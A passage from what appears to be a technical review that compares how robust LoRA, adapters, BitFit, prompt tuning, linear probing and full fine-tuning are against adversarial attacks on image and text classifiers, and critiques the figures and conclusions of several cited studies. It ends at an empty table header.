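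Li and colleagues write that linear probing and full fine-tuning "underperform across all datasets". Both are below the average of the seven methods on all five datasets, but full fine-tuning is only about 5% below it on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. Both also beat some parameter-efficient methods on Caltech-256, where full fine-tuning scores 0.26 and linear probing also scores higher than LoRA (0.23) and adapters (0.21). On CUB-200, adapters have the lowest area, although Li and colleagues write that linear probing and full fine-tuning do. In 25 comparisons with parameter-efficient tuning (five methods on five datasets), full fine-tuning loses 18, wins 5 and ties 2. Some of these comparisons are very close. Areas of 0.04 and 0.05 could be almost equal before rounding, and the table has no error ranges.

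The text also gives several percentages for the wrong dataset. The abstract gives Compacter an area 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but according to the table, its area is 24% above average on that dataset and 57.5% above average on Stanford Dogs. The text also swaps BitFit's leads over the average, which should be 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning is 30% below average on CIFAR-100, not 20% as the text states. The version published at the ICCV conference in 2025 has the same areas and the same errors as the preprint.

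The more serious problem is that these results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that methods which update the attention layers, such as LoRA and Compacter, tend to balance accuracy and robustness better, while BitFit suits simple tasks. BitFit beats LoRA on all five datasets and ranks first or second on each. Compacter and ordinary adapters sit in the same places in the network and narrow the vectors by the same factor. On Caltech-256 they also use the same learning rate, yet one has the best area and the other the worst, so location can't explain the difference.

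The number of trained weights does not consistently predict robustness. On Caltech-256 and CUB-200, the three methods that train between 0.07% and 0.13% of the weights are the most robust, but on CIFAR-10, Compacter and (IA)³ fall behind LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA ranks from 1 to 20 and with adapters of different widths all had low robust accuracy, which varied little and had no consistent link to the number of trained weights. BitFit's lead over full fine-tuning is the most consistent result in the table, but nobody has a tested explanation for it.

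### Prompts, adapters and LoRA against linear probing

*Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares four parameter-efficient methods on VTAB-1K, a collection of 19 varied image tasks with 1,000 training images each. The methods are prompt tuning with 20 prompts at the first layer, adapters, LoRA of rank 8, and AdaptFormer, which places an adapter alongside the feed-forward part instead of after it. The baseline is linear probing. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so its results can be used to rank the four methods by robustness but not to compare them with full fine-tuning.

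The attacks were FGSM and five-step PGD, both with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), tested on 500 images per task. The next table averages the PGD results over the 19 tasks. The clean accuracy of linear probing and the attack success rates are calculated from the published group averages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 56.27% | 22.95% | 33.32 | 59.2% |
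| Prompts | 59.52% | 25.31% | 34.21 | 57.5% |
| Adapters | 67.43% | 31.32% | 36.11 | 53.6% |
| AdaptFormer | 68.72% | 31.00% | 37.72 | 54.9% |
| LoRA | 67.72% | 32.03% | 35.69 | 52.7% |

Linear probing is the least robust of the five methods by both robust accuracy and attack success rate, although Ruan and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust because its accuracy drops by the fewest points. Measuring the drop in points favours models that had little accuracy to lose. On VTAB-1K's structured tasks, linear probing's accuracy fell from 35.90% to 5.13%, so the attack overturned six of every seven correct answers, yet this was still the smallest drop in points for that group of tasks. LoRA's accuracy fell by more points, from 55.10% to 18.93%, but it kept over a third of its correct answers.

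LoRA does best on the two more informative measures, but it leads adapters and AdaptFormer by only a point or less in robust accuracy and about one and two points in attack success rate. With 500 test images per task, each average robust accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, and variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. These three methods therefore seem roughly tied, ahead of prompts and linear probing.

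Which method looks most sensitive to its number of trainable weights also depends on the measure of robustness. Judging by the drop from clean to robust accuracy, Ruan and colleagues found prompts the least sensitive and LoRA the most. Yet going from 10 prompts to 200 raised robust accuracy from 20.69% to 28.99%. The drop changed little because clean accuracy rose slightly more, from 54.61% to 64.24%. LoRA's robust accuracy stayed between 29.31% and 33.55% for ranks from 4 to 64. Widening adapters from 4 to 64 lowered robust accuracy from 31.92% to 25.82% and clean accuracy by nearly 10 points. So adding trainable weights had no uniform effect here either, and much of the effect came from changes in clean accuracy.

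On the group of four specialised tasks, accuracy under PGD was 3 to 6 points higher than under FGSM for every method. This suggests a problem with the PGD attack, since its five steps should fool the model at least as often as FGSM's single step within the same perturbation budget. Some images counted as robust under PGD must therefore have adversarial examples that FGSM found.

### What a very small budget can show

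Both sets of experiments had to use small perturbation budgets to show any difference, because ordinarily trained models score close to 0% at the usual 8/255. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) described attacks with full access to the model as extremely effective against transformers at about that budget. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarially trained classifiers, keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

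Even the perturbation budget used by Ruan and colleagues may be too large for an ordinary model to withstand under a thorough attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports about 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget of 0.01, both with 40 PGD steps and with AutoAttack. The 31% or 32% that adapters and LoRA kept on VTAB-1K may be partly due to easier tasks and partly due to the weak attack, but one can't tell how much each contributed without rerunning the experiment.

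A comparison at 1/255 measures how sensitive a model is to changes very close to the original image, which is useful for finding out what tuning does to a network. It doesn't show which model would be more robust at a larger budget, since two models can change rank as the budget grows and will be equal once both reach zero accuracy. None of the differences in this section matter for someone choosing a tuning method to defend against an attacker with a budget of 8/255, who needs adversarial training whichever weights they train.

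### Stopping time, learning rate and backbone

On Caltech-256, stopping near step 400 instead of at the end gave about 15 points more robust accuracy, a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods. Two methods that learn at different speeds can therefore look different at step 1,000 just because one is further along. The area under the frontier reduces this problem, but comparing methods at equal clean accuracy would be a more direct test.

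The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is harder to control for because methods need different ones. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained LoRA at 0.0005, about 17 times the rate they used for the full model (0.00003). They chose the rates by grid search, which is normal practice, but a difference between the two models may come from the rate as well as the method.

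The listed learning rate for BitFit and linear probing is 0.00001 on four datasets and 0.000005 on CUB-200. These values conflict with the stated rule that both methods used ten times a base rate of at least 0.00001, which would make their rates at least 0.0001. The rates for the other five methods all fit the rule. If the listed values are correct and not misprints, BitFit, the most robust method on CIFAR-10, used a learning rate 50 times lower than LoRA's, which may partly explain its advantage.

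The learning rate alone can change robustness by a large amount, and in opposite directions for different attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from scratch at different learning rates and attacked it at 8/255. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy from 0% to 48% against adversarial examples transferred from other models, but halved it from 26% to 13% against an attack allowed 500 queries. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. They argue that low rates produce a less smooth model, which examples built on smoother models tend not to fool but which a query attack can fool with smaller changes. Neither attack had access to the model's gradients, so these results don't predict robustness to PGD.

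The evidence on fine-tuning learning rates comes from images that differ naturally from the training data. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports a robustness score of −38.1 (lower is worse) for one fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, but −4.8 with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001. Full fine-tuning can therefore appear to damage robustness severely or hardly at all, depending on the training settings.

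Both adversarial comparisons used a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so they can't show whether a ranking would hold for another backbone. Under random image corruptions, the ranking may depend on the backbone. *MoPET* (2026) tested several tuning methods and backbones on corrupted medical images, and overall LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning. But with the DINOv3 backbone, full fine-tuning had the smallest loss of any combination tested (4.52 points) and AdaptFormer had the largest (29.91 points).

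## Text models tuned without adversarial training

There is less evidence for text models than for image models, and it doesn't show that any tuning method is clearly the most robust. Adapters were more robust than full fine-tuning in a 2021 experiment. In the most direct comparison, from 2025, full fine-tuning was the most robust method on a small model and about as robust as prefix-tuning on a larger one. Most of these differences are no larger than the difference made by changing the output layer of the same fully fine-tuned model.

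### An early result for adapters

*Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (Han, Pang and Wu, 2021) compares a fully tuned version of BERT with one tuned through adapters. Both were tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model has to label positive or negative. The synonym attack PWWS succeeded less often on the version with adapters.

Their explanation is that full fine-tuning can overfit to the new task, so that a small change in the input has a large effect on the prediction, while adapters change far fewer weights. They did not test this explanation, and training few weights does not necessarily keep the model's features close to the backbone's.

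The result comes from a single figure for one task and one attack. Both models also went through task-specific pretraining, an extra stage in which a model learns to fill in blanked-out words in the task's own texts before training on any labels. One model updated all its weights in both stages, while the other updated only its adapters. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Han and colleagues found that a long extra stage made the fully tuned model overfit but kept improving the one with adapters. The adapters' lead on SST-2 may therefore be partly due to this extra stage, which most developers skip.

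Chance may also affect the attack results. On RTE, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Han and colleagues trained each version ten times with different random seeds, and accuracy varied much more with full fine-tuning than with adapters. Attack success rates may vary in the same way, but Han and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the attack.

### Prompt-based tuning with few examples

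*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of tuning ALBERT-xxlarge, a text model with 235 million weights. Four use only small samples of labelled examples, and three of those also add a text prompt to the input. All five update every weight, so the study shows how much other choices affect robustness but can't show whether freezing the backbone helps.

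The simplest prompt-based method, LM-BFF, adds a sentence with a blank to each input, along with a solved example for each class, and the model fills in the blank. PET trains four models with different prompts and combines their predictions. iPET runs PET in several rounds, and the models from each round label extra texts to train the models in the next round.

Nookala and colleagues tested models on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of GLUE inputs altered with 14 attack methods. They used its versions of six GLUE test sets, which cover sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and two versions of MNLI) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The relative drop is the share of GLUE accuracy that a model loses on AdvGLUE.

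| Method | Labelled examples | GLUE accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64 per class | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | Two sets of 64 per class | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that plain prompting is less robust than fine-tuning on all the data, and that combining prompts or adding unlabelled text reverses this. Their evidence for the first claim is weak. The relative drop for LM-BFF, the plain prompting method, is only 1.6 points larger on average than for fine-tuning. They write that LM-BFF does worse on four of the six tasks, but by accuracy it does worse on three (SST-2, QQP and RTE).

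Whether the second claim holds depends on how robustness is measured. PET and iPET lose a smaller share of their accuracy than the model trained on all the data, but that model still gets the most AdvGLUE examples right. Ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples per class has the lowest AdvGLUE accuracy, and its relative drop is the smallest because its accuracy was already low on the original examples.

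They suggest that PET helps because a change that misleads one model may not mislead the other three, and that iPET helps because its models are trained on more varied text. But iPET also used two sets of labelled examples. Doubling LM-BFF's examples from 64 to 128 per class raised AdvGLUE accuracy by 4.7 points on SST-2 and 4.6 points on one version of MNLI. iPET's lead over LM-BFF on those tasks was 11.8 and 13.2 points, so the additional labels could account for roughly a third of that lead.

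The backbone affected robustness much more than the tuning method did. Tuned with LM-BFF, BERT-large scored 29.9% on the AdvGLUE version of SST-2 and RoBERTa-large scored 58.8%, although their clean accuracies were only 3.7 points apart. Researchers who compare LoRA on one backbone with full fine-tuning on another could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the tuning method.

A fixed test set also can't measure worst-case robustness. The AdvGLUE examples were generated without access to the models in this study, so a model that resists them may still fail against an attack built for it.

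### The effect of the output layer

A text classifier usually gets a new output layer with random starting weights. Raman and colleagues tested how much this affects robustness by comparing it with fill-in templates, such as "The answer is ...". The model's pretrained word-prediction layer fills in the blank, and that word determines the class, so the model needs no new output layer. Both methods update every weight, so frozen weights can't explain a difference in robustness between them.

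When RoBERTa-base was tuned on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its accuracy under TextFooler was 28.2% with the standard head and 42.9% with the sentence templates. The result with templates was also higher than the 39.0% that the standard model reached with single-step adversarial training. The templates also raised GPT-2's accuracy under attack on BoolQ, from 20.2% to 28.7%. RoBERTa-base's clean accuracy was nearly the same with the standard head (80.6%) and the templates (82.0%).

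Raman and colleagues then varied the head and the number of templates. RoBERTa's standard head has two layers, a 768 by 768 matrix followed by a small matrix with one column per class. The table gives their results on BoolQ and AG News, a set of news items in four categories.

| Output of the fully fine-tuned model | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, TextFooler | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-layer head | 80.6% | 28.2% | 42.9% |
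| Small matrix only | 81.3% | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small matrix only, fitted before fine-tuning | 81.6% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Fitted small matrix plus a random 768 by 768 layer | 81.3% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| One template | 81.9% | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Four templates | 82.0% | 42.9% | 51.4% |

On BoolQ, about half of the 14.7-point gain comes from averaging over four templates, which the attacker has to overcome all at once. With one template, the model kept 35.9%, no better than an ordinary classifier with a smaller head. It kept between 36.1% and 38.5% with other single templates, and 36.8% with the meaningless "Ruby emerald" followed by a blank. On BoolQ, then, a single template seems to help mainly by avoiding the large random head. On AG News, a single template was about 2 points better than the smaller heads, but results for the same method varied by 1 or 2 points between runs.

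Random weights seem to reduce robustness. Putting a random 768 by 768 layer back into the model with the fitted head lowered robust accuracy by 3.6 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on AG News. Raman and colleagues also mention a sharp drop after adding untrained weights to the template method, but they give no figures. A likely mechanism is feature distortion, in which a random head produces nearly random errors early in training, and the gradients from those errors push the backbone away from the useful features it learned in pretraining.

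Templates did not improve robustness when RoBERTa started from random weights. On BoolQ, accuracy under attack was 11.7% for the template model and 14.8% for the standard one. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence that templates help because RoBERTa was also pretrained to fill in blanks. Feature distortion would explain the result equally well, since an untrained backbone has no learned features to distort.

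The meaning of the answer words made almost no difference. When the names "jack" and "john" replaced "false" and "true", four templates still kept 42.1% on BoolQ.

This matters for comparisons of tuning methods because the methods can also use different heads. LoRA of rank 8 on the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base trains 12 × 2 × 12,288 = 294,912 weights, while the large layer of the standard head alone has 589,824. Most of the trained weights would therefore be in the head. Comparing this model with a prompt-tuned model that uses the pretrained word-prediction layer would partly be a comparison of heads.

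Giving every method the same random head may also be unfair. In full fine-tuning, misleading gradients from the head can alter the whole backbone, whereas with LoRA or adapters they can alter only the added weights. If feature distortion is the main problem, a random head puts full fine-tuning at a disadvantage, which a developer could reduce by fitting the head first. Hua and colleagues found that head initialisation also affects robustness in image models. A fairer test would tune the same backbone with each method, starting from the same fitted head.

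### LoRA on larger language models

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked ten models tuned to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They fully fine-tuned seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with 110 million to 762 million weights. They used LoRA for GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B and Phi-2, which have 1.5 billion to 2.7 billion weights, because full fine-tuning would have needed too much computing power. The attacks were TextFooler and A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace.

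One experiment tested whether learning a related task first makes a model more vulnerable to attack. Each model learned its target task from 600 examples, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples of one of the other two tasks. The extra stage raised the attack success rate in 67 of 84 tests of fully fine-tuned models (80%) and in 21 of 36 tests of LoRA models (58%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

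The effect on LoRA models was mixed. Averaged over the two attacks, the success rate against Gemma 2B fell from 67.7% to 58.7% for political bias but rose from 42.6% to 49.9% for hate speech.

The LoRA models look more stable here, possibly because they were the largest. Turbal and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally changed less. GPT-2 large, which they fully fine-tuned, became more vulnerable in 6 of 12 tests, a smaller share than for the LoRA models.

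Without adversarial training, the LoRA models did worse than the fully fine-tuned ones. Averaged over the three tasks, attacks succeeded against the LoRA models 49.5% to 55.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% to 49.2% for the fully fine-tuned models. The most closely matched models are GPT-2 large (44.2%, full fine-tuning) and GPT-2 XL (49.5%, LoRA), but GPT-2 XL has twice as many weights. Turbal and colleagues did not tune any model both ways, so neither pattern can be attributed to LoRA.

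### Full and parameter-efficient tuning of the same model

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with both full fine-tuning and several parameter-efficient methods, then tested them on AdvGLUE. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training. The columns without RTE are calculated from the scores on the other five test sets.

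| Method | Base, all six | Base, without RTE | Large, all six | Large, without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 36.6% | 35.5% | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Prefix-tuning | 34.7% | 36.4% | 55.3% | 53.0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 30.9% | 32.6% | 54.0% | 52.7% |
| AdaLoRA | 30.1% | 30.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| BitFit | 28.2% | 27.9% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Full fine-tuning has the highest average on both models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. On RoBERTa-large, however, its lead over prefix-tuning is only 0.13 points. On RoBERTa-base, its lead depends heavily on RTE, where it scored 41.75% and the parameter-efficient methods scored between 22% and 30%. Without RTE, prefix-tuning has a higher average than full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.9.

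RTE is also one of the smallest of the six test sets. The parameter-efficient scores for RoBERTa-base are all multiples of 1/81, which matches the 81 sentence pairs in AdvGLUE's public RTE set. Full fine-tuning's lead over prefix-tuning on RTE therefore comes from about 13 sentence pairs. (For four of the RoBERTa-large models, the printed RTE scores seem to be 10 points too low, since the printed averages fit only the higher values. The table uses the printed averages.)

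In these text tests, BitFit has the lowest average in every column, although it was among the best methods in Li and colleagues' image experiments. Model size mattered more than the tuning method. Going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large raised the average by 19 to 25 points, several times the gap between the best and worst methods on either model.

The other test was Adversarial SQuAD, where a model answers questions about passages that contain distracting text added by an attacker. Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base gave exactly the right answer to 82.31% of the original questions and 70.06% of the adversarial ones. LoRA of rank 16 scored 79.00% and 68.24%. Full fine-tuning is more accurate under attack because it is better at the task to begin with, but it loses a slightly larger share of its accuracy (14.9% against 13.6%).

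Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that parameter-efficient tuning is more sensitive to perturbations. When full fine-tuning has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight is about zero, so a small change to the weights has only a second-order effect on the loss. Parameter-efficient tuning brings the gradient to zero only in the directions it trains. A weight change with a part $\epsilon_\perp$ outside those directions therefore adds a first-order term,

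$$\epsilon_\perp^\top \nabla_\theta L.$$

This argument is about changes to the weights, whereas an adversarial example changes the input. The extra term can also be negative and lower the loss, so the argument does not show that parameter-efficient tuning always suffers more. The theorem gives no reason to expect either method to do better on AdvGLUE.

### Current language models and code models

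Few direct comparisons cover current language models, and RoBERTa dates from 2019. Liu and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights, but for those models they measured ordinary accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, not robustness to attack. Full fine-tuning was more accurate at all three sizes.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite Ajinkya More's 2025 Purdue master's thesis as showing that LoRA resists textual noise and adversarial attacks better than full fine-tuning. They give no figures from the thesis, so its result can't be weighed against that of Liu and colleagues. Their own tests use random noise, such as deleted or swapped words, rather than attacks that search for a model's weak points. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, some models tuned with adapters, BitFit or LoRA lost more than half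 of their accuracy on noisy text.

Robustness comparisons are just as scarce for code models. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026) reports that parameter-efficient tuning roughly matches full fine-tuning on unaltered code when one model learns several code-analysis tasks, such as finding duplicated code and security flaws.

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tests attacks on models that identify who wrote a program, using GPT-4 to rewrite programs to mislead them. Code Llama, the only model tuned with LoRA, had the highest attack success rate, at 56.57%. The next highest was 42.18%, for a neural network that is not a language model. The paper suggests that tuning only part of Code Llama may explain its weakness.

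Model size is an equally good explanation. In the same experiment, models with 125 million weights were more robust than models with 223 million and 1.3 billion, and Code Llama is larger than all of them. Separating the two explanations would require attacking Code Llama after full fine-tuning, or one of the smaller models after LoRA.

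## Whether robustness from pretraining survives tuning

On tasks that suit the backbone, linear probing keeps most of the backbone's adversarial robustness. LoRA, adapters and prompts freeze the pretrained weights too, but training them on clean images usually destroys most of that robustness. When developers also train adversarially on the new task, parameter-efficient methods depend on a robust backbone much more than full fine-tuning does.

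### Retraining a robust network layer by layer

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, divided adversarially trained convolutional networks into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights, retrained it on clean images and attacked the network with 20 PGD steps at 8/255, then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Before retraining, robust accuracy was 45.84% for the CIFAR-10 network and 22.76% for the CIFAR-100 network. Retraining only the last few blocks did not lower robust accuracy, but retraining more of them made it drop suddenly.

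These networks were relearning their original task, and less robustness survives a change of task. To move the CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues either retrained only the last layer or trained every layer with a penalty for changing the features:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(z(x,\theta), y, w) + \lambda\,\|z(x,\theta) - z(x,\theta_0)\|_2.$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector, $w$ the last layer's weights, $\theta_0$ the robust backbone's original weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. All the training images were clean.

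| Backbone | Trained part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Last layer | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Robust | Last layer | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Robust | All layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Robust | All layers, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Robust | All layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Robust | All layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |

When the penalty was close to zero, full fine-tuning eliminated the robustness. With λ = 0.005, training still updated every layer, but the network was as robust as the frozen one and 7 points more accurate on clean images. Freezing is therefore not the only way to preserve robust features.

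Inherited robustness was also much lower than the robustness gained from adversarial training on the new task. A robust ImageNet backbone with a new last layer had 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 5/255, while a network of the same design trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had 53.11%. With very few training images per class on CIFAR-100, however, the frozen backbone beat adversarial fine-tuning in both clean and robust accuracy.

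Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, also transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but with a smaller network of 56 layers. They also tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting from either a robust or a standard backbone. The last three columns give accuracy under PGD at about 8/255.

| Retrained part | Clean accuracy (robust backbone, clean tuning) | Robust backbone, clean tuning | Robust backbone, adversarial tuning | Standard backbone, adversarial tuning |
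|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 64.9% | 12.0% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Last 18 layers | 84.6% | 12.5% | 39.1% | 1.0% |
| Whole network | 91.4% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 39.2% |

Retraining 18 layers instead of one on clean images raised clean accuracy by 20 points without reducing robustness, so the remaining robustness must have come from the earlier layers. Adversarially training those 18 layers could not make up for a standard backbone, which reached 1.0% robust accuracy compared with 39.1% for the robust one. When training updated the whole network, the two backbones differed by only 2 points.

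Davchev and colleagues chose which weights to train by their depth in the network. A newer method, from *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), chooses individual weights by their gradients on adversarial examples.

### Two kinds of backbone and six tuning methods

Hua and colleagues ran a similar comparison on transformers in 2024, testing five parameter-efficient methods besides full fine-tuning. They used ViT-Base and Swin, each in a standard version and a robust one. Both versions were pretrained on 1,000-class ImageNet, and the robust one was trained adversarially with three PGD steps at 4/255. Adversarial tuning on the new task and the test both used 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for Swin.

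| Method | CIFAR-10: standard backbone, adversarial tuning | CIFAR-10: robust backbone, clean tuning | CIFAR-10: robust backbone, adversarial tuning | Caltech-256: standard backbone, adversarial tuning | Caltech-256: robust backbone, clean tuning | Caltech-256: robust backbone, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.79% | 0.92% | 59.12% | 34.77% | 0.16% | 49.13% |
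| Adapters | 32.83% | 4.26% | 55.70% | 10.27% | 3.90% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 47.67% | 13.51% | 56.88% | 0.28% | 1.49% | 50.25% |
| Bias-only | 35.02% | 7.06% | 56.94% | 1.44% | 0.79% | 52.43% |
| Prompts at every layer | 35.12% | 14.62% | 57.38% | 18.36% | 11.50% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 1.62% | 21.91% | 37.30% | 0.60% | 47.10% | 54.47% |

With a standard ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning was the most robust method on both datasets and both architectures. No parameter-efficient method reached 20% on Caltech-256.

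Some of the very low scores come from failed training. On Caltech-256, LoRA's *clean* accuracy was 0.29% with Swin and 1.01% with ViT-Base, which is close to chance. On CIFAR-10, where training worked, LoRA was only 3 to 4 points less robust than full fine-tuning. The learning rate may have been too high on Caltech-256. According to the published settings for the robust Swin, LoRA did best on that dataset with the lowest rate Hua and colleagues tried, so an even lower rate might have helped the standard backbone.

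*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) also reports that, even at small perturbation budgets, adversarial tuning of standard backbones often gave much worse results than ordinary tuning, sometimes near guessing, because the models started to learn the new task only late in training. It proposes varying the perturbation budget on a schedule to address this. Part of the gap between standard and robust backbones may therefore be due to training difficulties that better settings could reduce. Better settings are unlikely to make linear probing of a standard backbone robust, because probing leaves the backbone's unstable features unchanged.

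Pretraining on a larger dataset did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. Hua and colleagues also adversarially tuned CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with captions on a far larger dataset. With full fine-tuning, CLIP's ViT-Base reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech-256, below the 50.45% and 25.91% of the version with standard ImageNet pretraining.

The robust backbone helped every method in every setting. Hua and colleagues write that full fine-tuning falls short of the other methods once the backbone is robust, but it still had the highest robust accuracy with Swin on CIFAR-10.

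### Inherited and newly trained robustness

Models tuned on clean data show how much robustness each method inherits from pretraining. On Caltech-256, linear probing of Swin kept 47.10% robustness, and adversarial training added only 7 points. LoRA kept 1.49%, even though it left all the pretrained weights unchanged. This is consistent with the theory, which gives no guarantee for LoRA.

Parameter-efficient tuning still tended to preserve more robustness than full fine-tuning. Excluding linear probing, it did so in 13 of 16 comparisons (four methods, two datasets and two architectures), though most of the differences were small. The best result was LoRA on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Base, which kept 21.58% robust accuracy and 97.80% clean accuracy. Linear probing did worse on both, with 19.87% and 89.57%. All these models would probably have kept more robustness at 4/255, the perturbation budget used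 in pretraining.

Hua and colleagues measure the robustness gained from adversarial tuning by taking the robust accuracy of an adversarially tuned model and subtracting that of a model tuned on clean data. By this measure, more than 99% of the robustness of fully fine-tuned Swin on Caltech-256 came from adversarial training on the new task rather than from the pretrained backbone.

Clean tuning shows how much robustness remains without further adversarial training, but it understates how much a robust backbone helps when developers do train adversarially. With the same adversarial training, the standard Swin reached 34.77% and the robust one 49.13%, so starting from the robust backbone added about 14 points, not 0.16. For prompts, the benefit was 35 points, compared with the 11.50% that survived clean tuning. Clean tuning probably erases robust features that adversarial tuning would have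 preserved and built on.

### When linear probing works

Linear probing did far better on Caltech-256 than on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues explain this by how well the backbone's features suit the new task. To test the idea, they compare linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT), first in clean accuracy after ordinary tuning and then in robust accuracy after adversarial tuning:

$$\mathrm{acc}^T = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(LP_{\text{std}}) - \mathrm{acc}(FT_{\text{std}})}{\mathrm{acc}(FT_{\text{std}})}, \qquad \mathrm{rob}^T = \frac{\mathrm{rob}(LP_{\text{adv}}) - \mathrm{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}.$$

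For Swin on Caltech-256, ordinary linear probing had 85.01% clean accuracy, a relative 3.3% lower than the 87.89% from full fine-tuning. After adversarial tuning, linear probing was 10.9% more robust than full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, linear probing had a relative 8.4% lower clean accuracy with ordinary tuning and was 36.9% less robust after adversarial tuning.

Across 51 models on five datasets, the two measures had a correlation of 0.896. If ordinary linear probing is nearly as accurate as ordinary full fine-tuning, which developers can check with little compute, adversarial linear probing is worth trying.

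The evidence for the correlation is limited. Hua and colleagues paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so the 30 points for CIFAR-10 come from five models of one kind and six of the other. These points are not independent because they share models, and five datasets are few for a general rule.

Shafahi and colleagues also found an effect of task similarity when they trained a robust network on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. With a new last layer, the network had 25.16% robust accuracy on the same 50 classes and 15.86% on the other 50.

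### Fitting the head before tuning

Linear probing preserves robust features but can't adapt them. Hua and colleagues therefore use it as a first stage, which they call robust linear initialisation:

1. Put a new last layer, or head, with random weights on a robust backbone.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the head on adversarial examples.
3. Add any adapters or LoRA matrices in such a way that they initially leave the output unchanged.
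4. Train adversarially again, updating either the whole model or the head and the added parts.

The second round of training usually starts from a random head. Starting from a fitted head instead should reduce feature distortion, which was probably the problem with random heads in Raman and colleagues' text experiments.

The published description of the third step can't be quite right for LoRA, because it has both matrices, $A$ and $B$, starting at zero. The gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor, so both would stay at zero and only the head would train. But on CIFAR-10, LoRA with the fitted head reached 58.62% robust accuracy, compared with 37.30% for linear probing, so the matrices clearly did train. Presumably, only one of them started at zero.

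Much of the benefit on Caltech-256 came from fitting the head first, even on clean images. Fully fine-tuned Swin had 49.13% robust accuracy with a random head, 52.85% with a head fitted on clean images and 55.42% with one fitted on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59.12%, 59.34% and 60.85%. The gain there was smaller, and most of it came from using adversarial images to fit the head.

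### Averages with and without Stanford Dogs

The head also changes which tuning method scores highest. The next table shows average robust accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs for the robust Swin after adversarial tuning. PGD used 8/255 on every dataset, while AutoAttack used 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others. The averages without Stanford Dogs come from the published scores for each dataset.

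| Method | Head | AutoAttack, all five | AutoAttack, without Dogs | PGD, all five | PGD, without Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
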